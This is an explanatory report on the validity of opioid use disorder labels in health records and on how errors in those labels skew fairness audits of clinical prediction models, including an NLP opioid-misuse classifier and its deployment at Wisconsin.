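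Developers also have to choose which F11 codes to count. F11.11 and F11.21 mean opioid abuse and opioid dependence in remission. *Trends in Opioid Use Disorder in the Veterans Health Administration, 2005-2022* left both out. So did *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* (Al Faysal, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Florida model that predicts a patient's first recorded diagnosis. *Identifying patients with opioid use disorder using International Classification of Diseases* (2023) compared codes at four clinics with the rest of the record. Of patients coded F11.21, 89% had a clinical diagnosis of the disorder, compared with 64% of those coded F11.10 (uncomplicated abuse). Patients coded F11.20 (uncomplicated dependence) included both people with the disorder and people with chronic pain who did not have it. Leaving out remission codes makes sense for predicting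 new cases, but it discards F11.21, one of the more reliable codes.

A clinician may enter a code for opioid use disorder on suspicion and rule the disorder out a week later, but the code stays in the record. To screen out such cases, *Criterion validity and divergent risk profiles of long-term opioid therapy* (2026), a study of Medicare and Medicaid data, required two diagnoses on separate days within two years. This rule misclassifies patients who have the disorder but only one coded visit as not having it.

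### Overdoses, treatment, notes and surveys

Developers can use other evidence alongside the codes or in place of them. Each kind includes some people without the disorder and misses some who have it.

| Evidence | Who it wrongly counts | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | Pain patients with physical dependence; suspected cases later ruled out | Anyone whose clinician did not recognize or code the disorder |
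| Overdose codes | People without the disorder who overdosed by accident | People with the disorder who never reached a hospital with an overdose |
| Treatment drugs | People taking buprenorphine or methadone for pain, or naltrexone for alcohol use disorder | Untreated people; many who get methadone from a clinic |
| Chart review | Patients whose notes suggest more than happened | Cases with no trace in the notes |
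| Survey answers | Pain patients who report tolerance or withdrawal | People who conceal their drug use |

Using treatment as the label for opioid use disorder misses most people who have it, although few people take addiction medication without a reason. A 2020 national survey counted 2.7 million Americans with the disorder, of whom only about one in nine had received medication for it (Eguale, Bastardot and colleagues, 2024, *A Machine Learning Application to Classify Patients at Differing Levels of Risk*). These surveys include people whom no doctor has diagnosed. They give a useful national total, but nobody can train a hospital's model on them because the answers are not linked to hospital records.

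Certified clinics dispense methadone for addiction directly, so it does not appear in pharmacy claims, and the 2026 Medicare and Medicaid study had to use the clinics' procedure codes instead. Privacy law can also keep addiction treatment out of the data. The federal regulation 42 CFR Part 2 generally requires treatment programs that receive federal support to get a patient's written consent before sharing records that identify the patient as having a substance use disorder. A hospital may therefore have no record of a patient's years of methadone treatment and label the patient 0, meaning no opioid use disorder.

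Combining several kinds of evidence finds more cases but also more false positives. *Brief Report on screening data from a randomized controlled trial* (Haber, Sanchez-Fat and colleagues, 2026) covers a trial at two urban teaching hospitals from October 2022 to October 2024. Software listed every inpatient whose health record contained at least one sign of opioid misuse, including codes, phrases in the notes such as "drug seeking", urine tests and earlier treatment. Staff who read the 9,140 records found no opioid misuse in about four in ten. One qualifying code, Z79.891, means only that a patient takes opioid painkillers long term. The team suggests that software able to recognize denials, such as "denies illicit drugs", would have helped.

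In a review of 125 charts, *Identifying Opioid Use Disorder in the Emergency Department* found that 96% of the patients flagged by its first algorithm had the disorder, compared with 80% for its second. Some classifiers that detect opioid misuse from clinical notes are trained on chart reviewers' judgments instead of diagnosis codes.

### Codes given to people without the disorder

For *Validity of Incident Opioid Use Disorder (OUD) Diagnoses in Administrative Data* (2021), Howell, Abel and colleagues read the charts of 90 veterans at three New England medical centers who had received a new F11.1 or F11.2 code between October 2016 and June 2018. They judged 56 of the diagnoses (62%) likely accurate and 26 (29%) likely inaccurate, and could not decide on the other eight. Twenty of the likely inaccurate diagnoses looked like administrative errors. For example, one veteran with alcohol use disorder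 got the code at a group class on naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses. In the other six, the clinician seems to have meant the diagnosis but misapplied it, usually to a patient taking long-term opioids for pain.

Arbino reports in *Validity of International Classification of Diseases Diagnostic Codes for Opioid Use* that a larger review of veterans' charts, led by the physician Pooja Lagisetty, had similar results. Of 520 veterans who received opioid diagnostic codes between 2012 and 2017, just under 60% were highly likely to have opioid use disorder. Another 16.5% showed limited signs of misuse, and nearly 20% were taking opioids as prescribed. The remaining charts had too little information to judge.

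These figures may somewhat understate the accuracy of the codes. Scherrer, Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Validating opioid use disorder diagnoses in administrative data*, point out that both teams read only about four months of notes per patient, while the diagnostic criteria allow symptoms to accumulate over a year. If the Lagisetty team had dropped the uninformative charts and counted limited misuse as the disorder, about 80% of the codes would have been correct. That definition is generous, though, because a patient who asks for an early refill twice does not necessarily have the disorder.

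### People who have the disorder and no code

Checking only coded patients gives a positive predictive value but cannot show how many cases lack a code. That requires reading the charts of patients without codes as well. *Development and validation of an electronic health records-based opioid use disorder algorithm* (Ranapurwala, Alam and colleagues, 2023) did this at four health systems in North and South Carolina. The cohort was 371,019 new patients from 2014 to 2017 who had at least two opioid prescriptions within six months. Addiction and pain specialists applied the DSM-5 criteria to 169 charts and found 54 cases.

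Diagnosis codes had a sensitivity of 10.3%, a specificity of 99.5% and a positive predictive value of 81.7%. A patient with a code probably had the disorder, but about nine in ten patients with the disorder had no code. An algorithm that also used treatment procedures, long-term high doses, overdoses and repeated emergency visits for opioids raised sensitivity to 23.0% but lowered positive predictive value to 61.7%.

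The 10.3% estimate depends heavily on a few charts. Among the 169 charts, 32 of the 54 cases had a code, a sensitivity of 59%, which Scherrer and colleagues quote from an earlier report by the same team. But the team had deliberately oversampled the patients its algorithms flagged, who were only 2% to 3% of the cohort. Specialists found the disorder in 8 of the 86 unflagged charts. If the same share of all unflagged patients had the disorder, more than 30,000 patients had an unrecorded disorder, and the sensitivity of the codes falls to about 10%. If specialists had found four such charts instead of eight, the estimated sensitivity would have nearly doubled. The paper's confidence interval of 10.1% to 10.6% is far too narrow for an estimate based on so few charts.

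Other evidence also suggests that codes miss most cases. *Assessment of Probable Opioid Use Disorder Using Electronic Health Record Documentation* reviewed charts at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system. Of 16,253 patients in a program that monitors opioid prescriptions, 2% had a diagnosis code for the disorder, but reviewers found moderate to severe disorder in 67% of the sampled patients who kept to their opioid agreement and 78% of those who broke it. Scherrer and colleagues think the reviewers' criteria were too broad because they included such things as difficulty tapering the dose. Even if the true rates were several times lower, the codes would still have missed most cases.

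Opioid use disorder can go uncoded for several reasons. It can be hard to recognize in a patient who is also in pain, and many doctors outside addiction medicine have had little training in it. Ranapurwala and colleagues add that a recorded diagnosis can harm a patient's insurance, employment and medical care. To protect a patient, a doctor may describe the problem in the notes but leave out the code.

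Models trained on codes have the same gaps. *Wisdom of the CROUD* (Reps, Cepeda and Ryan, 2020) used four American insurance claims databases covering 2000 to 2018. It labeled patients as positive if their claims showed opioid abuse, dependence or treatment within a year of their first opioid prescription. Between 0.04% and 0.26% of patients met this definition, while Ranapurwala and colleagues estimated that 14% to 15% of their cohort had the disorder. First-time users should have a lower rate than patients with repeated prescriptions, but the difference is probably less than fiftyfold.

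### MedAware's categories and clinicians' chart review

Eguale and colleagues tested a commercial program from the Israeli company MedAware on outpatient records from 2010 to 2013 at two American academic medical centers. The program's label for opioid use disorder combined diagnosis codes, medication use and experts' annotations. It is a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, and it uses age, sex, prescriptions and diagnoses from the health record. Of 78,587 patients without cancer who had an opioid prescription, the program rated 64% not high risk, 21% high risk and 15% as having or probably having the disorder. It alerts clinicians to patients in the last two categories.

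The researchers drew 60 patients at random from each category. Clinicians who did not know the program's rating read the charts and agreed on their own rating.

| MedAware's rating | Clinicians: not high risk | Clinicians: high risk | Clinicians: suspected or confirmed disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not high risk | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| High risk | 7 | 36 | 17 |
| Suspected or confirmed disorder | 1 | 5 | 54 |

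The clinicians agreed that 112 of the 120 patients with an alert were at high risk or above, a positive predictive value of 93.3%. The program had alerted on 112 of the 136 patients they put in the two higher categories, a sensitivity of 82.4%. This figure is too high for the same reason as the 59% in the Carolinas. Patients without an alert made up a third of the charts but 64% of the population, and clinicians put 40% of them in a higher category. Scaled to the full population, the program caught about 26,000 higher-risk patients and missed about 20,000. The corrected sensitivity is 56.6% and the corrected specificity is 94.2%.

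These figures are for "high risk or suspected disorder", which is much broader than a diagnosis. The clinicians' ratings imply that 59% of all the patients were in this group, and a high positive predictive value is easy to reach when the base rate is that high. If only suspected or confirmed disorder counts, the same weighting implies that about 26% of patients had it and that MedAware's top category included about half of them.

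The clinicians' ratings are also an uncertain standard. Before discussing their ratings, two reviewers agreed on 126 of the 180 patients, and the program matched their final consensus on 126 patients as well. The program rated the risk too low for 41 of the 54 patients on whom it disagreed with the clinicians. For 27 of those 41, the clinical notes held relevant information that the program could not read, such as social circumstances or attendance at a drug treatment service. Software bugs, including wrong dosage units, contributed to 10 of the 54 disagreements.

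Eguale and colleagues did not report accuracy by race, and their sample included only 11 Black and 3 Asian patients. The program put 15.8% of white patients, 13.3% of Black patients and 6.8% of Asian patients in its top category. Without a large enough chart review in each group, it is unclear which of these rates is most accurate. The records predate the US switch to ICD-10 in October 2015, so the program's accuracy on current records may differ.

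### Who gets a diagnosis

Racial gaps in recorded diagnoses can be large. In *Examining Racial/Ethnic Differences in Patterns of Opioid Prescribing*, Flores, Sharp and colleagues (2023) used health records from a Massachusetts safety-net system for January 2016 to August 2018. They followed 22,201 primary care patients who had an opioid prescription and no earlier diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Clinicians later diagnosed it in 6.71% of white patients, 1.11% of Latino patients, 0.78% of Black patients and 0.08% of Asian patients. White patients still had the highest rate after adjustment for age, sex, chronic pain and other diagnoses.

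Some of the gap is probably real, because white patients received an average of 9.7 opioid prescriptions, compared with 6.4 for Black patients. But 50% more prescriptions can hardly explain an eightfold gap in diagnoses. Opioid deaths in Massachusetts also rose 155% among Black residents between 2015 and 2020, compared with 20% among white residents, although many of those deaths involved illicit drugs. Missed diagnoses among Black patients could account for part of the gap, but the study cannot show how much.

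The gap was reversed in another health system. *A Comparison of Veterans with Problematic Opioid Use* (Workman, Kupersmith and colleagues, 2024) covers 222,371 veterans treated in the Baltimore and Washington areas between 2012 and 2019. About 5% of Black veterans and 2.4% of white veterans had an opioid code. Only 6,997 patients had a code, but software that searched clinical notes for descriptions of problematic opioid use identified another 57,331. The researchers suggest that patients and clinicians in a region with many government employees may fear that a recorded diagnosis would endanger a job.

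Among veterans with either a code or a description in the notes, about 12% of Black patients and 11% of white patients had the code. The gap between men (about 12%) and women (under 5%) was larger. On this evidence, a model trained on codes would learn mostly from men. However, the software flagged a patient based on a single passage, and its search terms included general ones such as "withdrawal" and "substance abuse". Some of the 57,331 may have had a problem with another drug or none at all. If such errors are more common among women, the true gap between men and women is smaller.

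*Evaluation of Administrative Data for Identifying Maternal Opioid Use at Delivery* examined Florida mothers whose newborns had drug withdrawal, and confirmed opioid use in 99.7% of those with an opioid code. Many mothers who had used opioids had no code, and the chance of having one varied with race and ethnicity, prenatal care and type of hospital. The study covered any opioid use, not only opioid use disorder.

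Age is linked mainly to incorrect diagnosis codes. Howell and colleagues report in their results that likely accurate diagnoses were more common among younger veterans, but they state the opposite in their abstract. The finding in the results fits the errors better, since long-term opioid treatment for pain was a common reason for a doubtful code.

Adding treatment to the label may widen the gaps, because some groups receive treatment less often than others. *Disparities in Treatment and Referral After an Opioid Overdose*, a national study of 1,683 emergency patients, found racial disparities in referral to outpatient care. *Rates of buprenorphine prescribing and racial disparities among patients with opioid overdose* found that a smaller share of Black patients than white patients in Alabama received a buprenorphine prescription. *Racial, ethnic, and sex disparities in buprenorphine treatment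 from emergency departments* cites research showing that women also receive buprenorphine less often than men. But it notes that in one study of five health systems, the racial gap disappeared after researchers accounted for the discharge diagnosis. Where such gaps exist, a treatment-based label will identify a larger share of uncoded cases among white men than among Black patients or women.

### What unequal coding does to measured error rates

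Suppose groups E and F each have 100 patients with the disorder. Clinicians have coded 60 of the patients in group E and 40 in group F. A model flags 80% of the coded cases and 20% of the uncoded ones in both groups.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Coded cases | 60 | 40 |
| Coded cases flagged | 48 | 32 |
| Uncoded cases flagged | 8 | 12 |
| Measured false negative rate | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
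| True false negative rate | 44 of 100 (44%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

An auditor who has only the codes measures a parity ratio of exactly 1 and passes the model, but the true ratio is 56/44, or 1.27, which is above the usual limit of 1.25. Readmissions missing from the records at random did not bias the false negative rate, but the opioid use disorder cases missing from the codes are the ones the model is worst at finding.

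Models trained on diagnosis codes probably find coded cases more easily than uncoded ones, because they learn the characteristics of diagnosed patients. In the veterans' data, patients with a code averaged 51 outpatient visits, and 67% had another drug addiction. Patients whose opioid problem appeared only in the notes averaged 33 visits, and 19% had another drug addiction. Such a model is therefore more likely to miss a patient who rarely sees a doctor and has no other recorded addiction.

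Uncoded cases also lower the measured positive predictive value, as missing readmissions did. Suppose each group also has 900 patients without the disorder and the model flags 10% of them. The measured value is 33% in group E and 24% in group F, while the true values are 38% and 33%. The model therefore passes an audit of false negative rates and fails an audit of positive predictive values (24/33 is 0.73), and both results are wrong.

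The size of the hidden gap depends on how often each group's cases are coded. If c is the share of true cases with a code, the actual false negative rate in this example is 1 − 0.8c − 0.2(1 − c), which simplifies to 0.8 − 0.6c. If 10% of true cases are coded, as estimated in the Carolinas, the actual rate is 74%, although the measured rate is still 20%. At the coding rates in the veterans' notes, the actual rates would be about 73% for men and 77% for women. This gap is small only because the model misses most cases in both groups.

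Wrong codes distort the results in the other direction. Suppose 100 older patients have a code for opioid use disorder, but 40 of them are just taking opioids for pain as prescribed. If the model correctly leaves 30 of those 40 unflagged, the audit still counts those 30 as false negatives. Older patients may then appear to be underdiagnosed, although the actual problem is that some were diagnosed by mistake.

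An auditor can estimate the true rates by having clinicians read a random sample of charts from each group, including patients with neither a code nor a flag. If 9% of unflagged patients have the disorder, as in the Carolinas, clinicians would need to read about 540 of their charts per group to find 50 missed cases. Chart review still misses patients whose notes never mention the problem, so Scherrer and colleagues propose structured diagnostic interviews with patients as the standard.

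## A classifier that reads clinical notes for opioid misuse

Diagnosis codes miss most patients with an opioid problem, but clinicians often describe the problem in their notes. A research group in Chicago built a program that reads those notes, and some of its members later deployed a successor at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. In 2021 the group audited the Chicago program by race and found that it missed opioid misuse in Black patients almost twice as often as in white patients.

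### How the classifier turns notes into a score

Sharma, Dligach and colleagues (2020), in *Publicly available machine learning models for identifying opioid misuse*, built the classifier from health records at Loyola University Medical Center, a teaching hospital near Chicago. They wanted other hospitals to be able to download it, but a model trained on raw text can store names and other private details, so they trained theirs on medical codes instead. A free program called cTAKES finds the medical terms in each note and replaces them with codes from a dictionary that the National Library of Medicine maintains. "Heroin", "heroin abuse" and "history of heroin abuse" each have a different code. Words that match no medical term are left out, including the patient's name.

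The codes from every note in a hospital stay then go into a neural network, which represents each code as a list of numbers adjusted during training. A layer of 1,024 filters scans these lists, and each filter learns to respond to certain kinds of code. Later layers combine the responses into a probability of opioid misuse. The filters look at one code at a time because the order of codes in clinical text usually means little. The network can therefore detect that a chart mentions both heroin and withdrawal, but not whether the two terms appeared in the same sentence.

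### How chart reviewers made the labels

Loyola had 161,520 adult hospital stays between January 2007 and September 2017. A random sample of 1,000 might have included only a dozen patients who misused opioids, so the team oversampled likely cases. It drew patients with opioid-related diagnosis codes, positive urine tests, chronic pain codes, or orders for naloxone or a urine drug screen, and added patients of similar age and sex who had none of these.

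A trained reviewer read each chart and rated the likelihood of misuse. Before working alone, the reviewer had to agree closely with two specialists on a set of charts.

| Rating | What the chart had to contain |
|---|---|
| Definite | The patient told a provider about misuse, or a provider recorded current misuse |
| Highly probable | More than one of the "probable" signs, or a mention of opioid dependence plus suspected misuse |
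| Probable | Past misuse with nothing current, aberrant drug behavior, or misuse of another drug (except alcohol) by a patient with prescribed opioids |
| Uncertain or definitely not | None of the above |

The team counted the top three ratings as opioid misuse, which gave 337 cases. This broad label includes a patient who stopped using heroin years ago, and one who takes oxycodone as prescribed and also uses cocaine. It leaves out anyone whose misuse nobody wrote down, because the reviewer relied on the notes. The classifier read the same notes, and if it also rates such a patient negative, the test counts the result as correct.

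On the 200 patients the team held back for testing, the classifier had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 79% and a positive predictive value of 82%. Simple rules, based mostly on urine tests, caught more cases (87%) but had a positive predictive value of only 68%. The classifier's positive predictive value is high partly because a third of the sample misused opioids. If the rate of misuse were 1.1% and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of flagged patients would be cases.

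### The test at a second hospital

Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, ran the classifier on notes from October 2017 to December 2019 at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. The labels came from screening by Rush nurses, who asked inpatients how often in the past year they had used an illegal drug, or a prescription drug for non-medical reasons. Patients who reported any use then took a ten-question drug screening questionnaire. The label was positive if they scored 2 or more and the drugs included an opioid. Staff completed the screening for 56,227 of 82,881 unplanned hospital stays, and 628 of the screened stays (1.1%) were positive.

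The classifier's AUC at Rush was 0.99, higher than at Loyola, probably because the task was easier. Many of Loyola's non-cases resembled cases because they had chronic pain or a urine test, while most patients at Rush had no connection with opioids.

The classifier's probabilities were too high because a third of its training patients were misuse cases. The researchers corrected them with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed rate of misuse among patients with similar scores and keeps patients in the same order. They report a sensitivity of 0.81 and a positive predictive value of 0.72 after this step, but in their detailed results these two figures come from different thresholds. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

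| Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Cases caught, of 628 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cutoff on the original scores | 98% | 37% | 618 | 1,081 |
| 0.40 after correction | 83% | 69% | 521 | 234 |
| 0.42 after correction | 81% | 70% | 509 | 218 |
| 0.50 after correction | 78% | 72% | 490 | 190 |
| 0.55 after correction | 64% | 77% | 402 | 120 |

The correction did not change the ranking of patients, so the higher positive predictive value came entirely from flagging fewer people. Missed cases rose from 10 to about 120. With only the notes from the first 24 hours, when a screener would be most useful, the classifier had a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 61%.

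A reviewer then read the charts of patients who had screened negative but whom the classifier had flagged on the original scores. The reviewer rated opioid misuse as at least probable in 533 of the 1,081 charts. Afshar and colleagues take this as a sign that patients underreport their drug use to screeners. That is a good explanation for the 120 patients rated definite or highly probable, but the other 413 were rated only "probable", which includes past misuse and remission. The nurses had asked about the past year, so many of these patients may have answered truthfully.

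### The 2021 audit by race

Thompson, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, audited the classifier on the original 1,000 Loyola patients and 53,974 hospital stays from the Rush test. They compared false negative rates among Black, Hispanic, white and other patients, and used bootstrapping to estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws a new sample from the same patients, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the error rate each time. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

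The false negative rate was 0.32 for Black patients and 0.17 for white patients. It is unclear from the abstract which hospital these rates come from. If they come from Rush, where 336 Black and 196 white patients had reported opioid misuse, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The parity ratio, the Black patients' rate divided by the white patients' rate, is 1.9, well above the usual limit of 1.25. An auditor who compared sensitivities instead would get a ratio of 0.68/0.83, or 0.82, and pass the classifier.

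The Rush classifier missed Black patients who misused opioids more often than white patients who did, the reverse of the gaps in the readmission models. In Maryland, LACE missed a smaller share of readmitted Black patients because more Black patients were at high risk and scored above the threshold. Opioid misuse at Rush was also more common among Black patients (1.9%) than among white patients (0.8%), so a classifier that was equally informative for both groups should have missed Black patients no more often. The difference in base rates therefore cannot explain the gap at Rush, which suggests that either the notes or the classifier captured less about Black patients who misused opioids.

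The team used a method called LIME to find out which words drove the predictions. For a single patient, LIME removes some of the codes from the chart, measures how the score changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each code a weight. The researchers averaged the weights and compared them between racial groups, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Machine Learning, Natural Language Processing Addresses Bias*. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the top terms in every group.

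So the classifier relied on much the same words in everyone's chart, which makes it less likely that it had learned a separate, worse rule for Black patients. But clinicians may still have written those words less often, or written them differently, in the charts of Black patients who misused opioids. LIME cannot test this because it only explains the scores of existing notes.

The missed Black patients also had higher predicted risks of readmission and death than the missed white patients, and a higher predicted risk of death than the Black patients whom the classifier identified. One possible reason is that clinicians treating a patient in danger write about the danger and leave out the drug history. Afshar and colleagues note that hospital teams often concentrate on the acute illness. If that is the cause, the classifier fails most often when the patient is most at risk. The audit did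 not show, however, that missed patients died or were readmitted more often.

### Recalibrating the classifier for each group

Thompson and colleagues then adjusted the classifier without retraining it, which removed the gap in false negative rates with little change in the groups' other error rates. Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang (2026), in *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders*, describe the approach as setting a separate threshold for each group so that the groups' error rates match.

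To make this adjustment with the Rush figures, the analyst first measures each racial group's false negative rate at the shared threshold. The classifier would miss 32% of the Black patients who misuse opioids, or about 108 of 336. The analyst then lowers the threshold for Black patients until the rate falls to 17%, which leaves about 57 missed. White patients keep the original threshold, so their errors stay the same.

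Among all Rush patients, lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.40 caught 119 more cases and added 114 false positives. If the ratio is similar for Black patients, finding the extra 50 or so cases would mean wrongly flagging about 50 more of the 17,232 Black patients without opioid misuse, which would raise their false positive rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The increase looks small because so many patients do not misuse opioids. Positive predictive value reflects the added false positives more clearly, since it fell from 77% to 69% over the same range of thresholds.

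An analyst can get the same result by correcting the probabilities separately for each race and keeping one threshold. This can move a Black patient above a white patient who had a higher original score, whereas correcting everyone's scores together, as in the external validation, cannot change the ranking.

Whether this is fair depends on whether the same original score indicated the same risk of opioid misuse for Black and white patients. If it did, a lower threshold for Black patients flags people at lower risk, which is the policy Corbett-Davies and Goel object to. If the scores understated Black patients' risk, the separate threshold corrects that error. An auditor could check by comparing rates of opioid misuse among Black and white patients with the same score.

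A threshold chosen from a few hundred cases may not equalize the rates among next year's patients, so the hospital has to check it on new patients. The software also needs each patient's race, which Zhu and colleagues point out is often missing or unreliable in health records. Other methods avoid separate thresholds by changing how the model is trained.

### Counting the cases nobody looked for

Calculating the classifier's false negative rate requires a count of the patients it missed, and hospitals have no routine reason to read the charts of patients it did not flag. The audit could include this rate because both datasets had a label for every patient, flagged or not.

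The reviewer at Loyola read all 1,000 charts, but the team had oversampled likely cases, as Ranapurwala and colleagues did in the Carolinas. The classifier's false negative rate across the hospital may therefore be higher than the rate measured on those charts.

At Rush, the questionnaire supplied the labels without chart review, and it missed the third of patients whom staff did not screen. In a later comparison, unscreened patients at Rush left against medical advice more often than screened ones. Patients who misused opioids also left this way more often than other patients (9.5% against under 1%), so opioid misuse may have been more common in the unscreened group. The questionnaire also misses anyone who hides their drug use. A patient who hides it from the nurse may hide it from the doctor too, so the classifier will probably miss the same person. If one racial group has more reason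 to conceal drug use, the measured false negative rate will understate the true rate more for that group than for others.

A hospital with neither kind of label can have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged charts, but when misuse is rare, few of those charts will contain a case. Suppose a screener flags 150 of 10,000 patients, and 105 of those 150 misuse opioids. Clinicians then read the charts of 500 random patients from the 9,850 it did not flag and find two more cases. Scaled up to all 9,850, that is about 39 missed cases, for a false negative rate of 39/(39 + 105), or 27%. With only two cases found, however, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 57%. Comparing two racial groups this way would take thousands of charts.

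Reading the charts of patients who score just below the threshold finds missed cases much more efficiently than sampling from all unflagged patients. At Rush, about 970 patients scored below the 0.42 threshold but above the much lower cutoff on the original scores. About 109 of them, or one in nine, had reported opioid misuse, compared with about one in 470 among all unflagged patients. An auditor could read most of the charts in this middle band and a small random sample of the rest, then weight the results from each group by the group's size. The random sample is still needed to find cases that scored far below the threshold.

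### The successor model

Wisconsin uses a different model, SMART-AI. In *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022) kept the method of converting notes to medical codes for a neural network but trained the network from scratch.

| | Classifier audited in 2021 | SMART-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sample of 1,000 Loyola patients, 2007–2017 | 54,915 Rush hospital stays, October 2017–December 2019 |
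| Label | Chart review | Questionnaires |
| Notes used | The whole stay | The first 24 hours |
| What it detects | Opioid misuse | Alcohol, opioid and other drug misuse |
| False negative rate by race | Opioid misuse: 32% Black, 17% white | Any substance: 18% Black, 19% white |

In tests on 16,917 Rush stays from 2020, SMART-AI identified 87% of the patients who had reported opioid misuse, with a positive predictive value of 76%. On the Loyola charts, its AUC for opioid misuse was 0.94.

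The similar false negative rates for Black and white patients are encouraging, but they combine all substances. Of the 1,023 patients who misused anything, 466 misused only alcohol and 341 only opioids. The model could miss a larger share of Black patients among those who misuse opioids and a larger share of white patients among those who misuse alcohol, and the combined rates could still be similar.

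False positive rates were less even across races. The abstract gives a rate of 0.03 for both races, but the detailed results give 0.03 for Black patients and 0.01 for white patients. The other published rates imply that SMART-AI wrongly flagged about 150 of 5,745 Black patients and 80 of 5,803 white patients. It also missed 22% of women who misused a substance and 16% of men, a ratio of 1.4. Afshar and colleagues concluded that there were no major disparities in either error rate, but noted that 29% of flagged Black patients were false positives, compared with 22% of flagged white patients. They suggested that the 2021 corrections could be considered before deployment.

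### Bringing it to Wisconsin

*Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes how the University of Wisconsin prepared SMART-AI for use. A physician checked its output on 100 hospital stays from 2021, chosen to include extra patients with substance use codes. Sensitivity was 93%, with a confidence interval of 66% to 99%. That interval corresponds to about 14 cases, too few to compare any two groups.

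The team also did not use the part of cTAKES that recognizes denials, which Sharma and colleagues had used at Loyola to distinguish "heroin abuse" from "no heroin abuse". Without it, a note that a patient denies using heroin can produce the same code as a note that the patient uses it. The network may partly compensate by using the other codes in the chart. If clinicians ask some groups about heroin more often and record the denials, those groups could get more false alerts.

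The model can also react to old events. In the team's published example, it gave a score of 0.68 to an emergency department note about a man with abdominal pain whose medical history includes a heroin overdose. Someone who has survived an overdose may well benefit from a specialist's visit, but the alert would appear whether or not the man still used opioids.

The protocol called for a hospital committee to audit the tool's fairness every quarter. In their 2024 report on the results, Afshar and colleagues described the screener's fairness metrics as excellent. The three papers they cited for this and the screener's other qualities included the Thompson audit, which found a large racial gap in the earlier classifier.

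### Eight months of alerts

*Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the Wisconsin study, compared hospital stays before and after the alert was introduced. In the first period, March to October of 2021 and 2022, doctors requested addiction consults on their own initiative. In the second, the same months of 2023, they could still do so, but the alert also appeared. The two periods covered 51,760 adult hospital stays, about two-thirds of them in the first.

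| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had an addiction consult | 1.35% (460) | 1.51% (267) |
| All patients who received medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% |
| Consulted patients readmitted to the same hospital within 30 days | 13.7% (63) | 7.9% (21) |
| Consulted patients with any hospital or emergency visit within 30 days | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| All patients readmitted within 30 days | 13.9% | 14.0% |

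The study showed what it was designed to show, that consults did not become much rarer. The small increase could easily be chance. The margin allowed for a drop of half a percentage point, which the team chose when it expected about 3% of patients to need a consult. The actual starting rate was 1.35%, so consults could have fallen by more than a third and stayed within the margin. An alert was also unlikely to make doctors request fewer consults.

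The fall in readmissions is harder to credit to the alert, because doctors ordered only 34 of the 267 consults through it. At the earlier readmission rate of 13.7%, about 32 of the other 233 patients would have been readmitted, but only 21 of all 267 were. Even if the 34 consults ordered through the alert had prevented every readmission among those patients, they would account for only about 5 of the roughly 16 readmissions that the researchers estimate were avoided. The university's announcement nevertheless describes the patients with lower odds of readmission as ones the AI had identified.

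Afshar and colleagues suggest that the repeated alerts, a median of 10 per flagged stay, reminded doctors that the addiction service existed, which could have prompted them to order consults in the usual way. But the screener flagged only 157 stays, so at least 110 of the consulted patients never set off an alert. Some of them may have had a consult before their score reached the threshold.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alert's effect from everything else that changed between 2021 and 2023. Among patients who had consults, fewer had alcohol misuse (22.5%, down from 32.0%) or liver disease (5.2%, down from 10.7%), and either change could lower readmissions. Illegal drugs and the addiction team's practice also change from year to year. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, insurance and a general illness score, but not for causes they had not measured. A trial that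 switched the alert on in randomly chosen wards would have dealt with most of these problems.

As consults increased, the share of consulted patients who received no medication for opioid use disorder also rose, from 43.5% to 53.2%. The newer patients may have had milder problems or not wanted medication.

### What the program cost

Setting up the screener cost $355,700, mostly for staff and computing, and running it for eight months cost another $106,100. The researchers divided the running cost by their estimate of 15.6 avoided readmissions to get $6,801 each, which they compared with an average cost of $16,300 for a readmission. The confidence interval for the number of avoided readmissions runs from 2.1 to 27.1, and at the low end each avoided readmission cost about $50,000.

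UW School of Medicine and Public Health reported that the program saved $108,800, but this appears to be a mistake, because that figure is 16 readmissions multiplied by $6,801, the cost of avoiding each one. Using the study's numbers, avoiding 15.6 readmissions at $16,300 each would save about $254,000, or $148,000 after running costs. At that rate, the program would recover the rest of its start-up cost about 11 months after the study. If only 5 of the avoided readmissions were due to the alert, each one cost more than $20,000 to avoid, and the program lost money.

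### Results by race, and later audits

The Wisconsin researchers did not report the screener's error rates by race in either their 2024 account or the supplement to *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*. They included race only as a characteristic to adjust for. The supplement shows that women had lower odds of a consult than men over both periods combined (odds ratio 0.75), but not whether the alert widened or narrowed any gap.

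In the 2024 report, Black patients made up 11.5% of consulted patients before the alert (53 of 460) and 16.5% after (44 of 267). One would expect a screener that overlooked Black patients to lower their share, but the increase could be chance, and most of the consults did not come through the alert. About 6% of the Wisconsin hospital's patients were Black, compared with about a third at Rush. Even with a perfect label for every patient, a false negative rate based on 44 Black patients would have a margin of error of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. A reliable audit would need several years of data or several hospitals.

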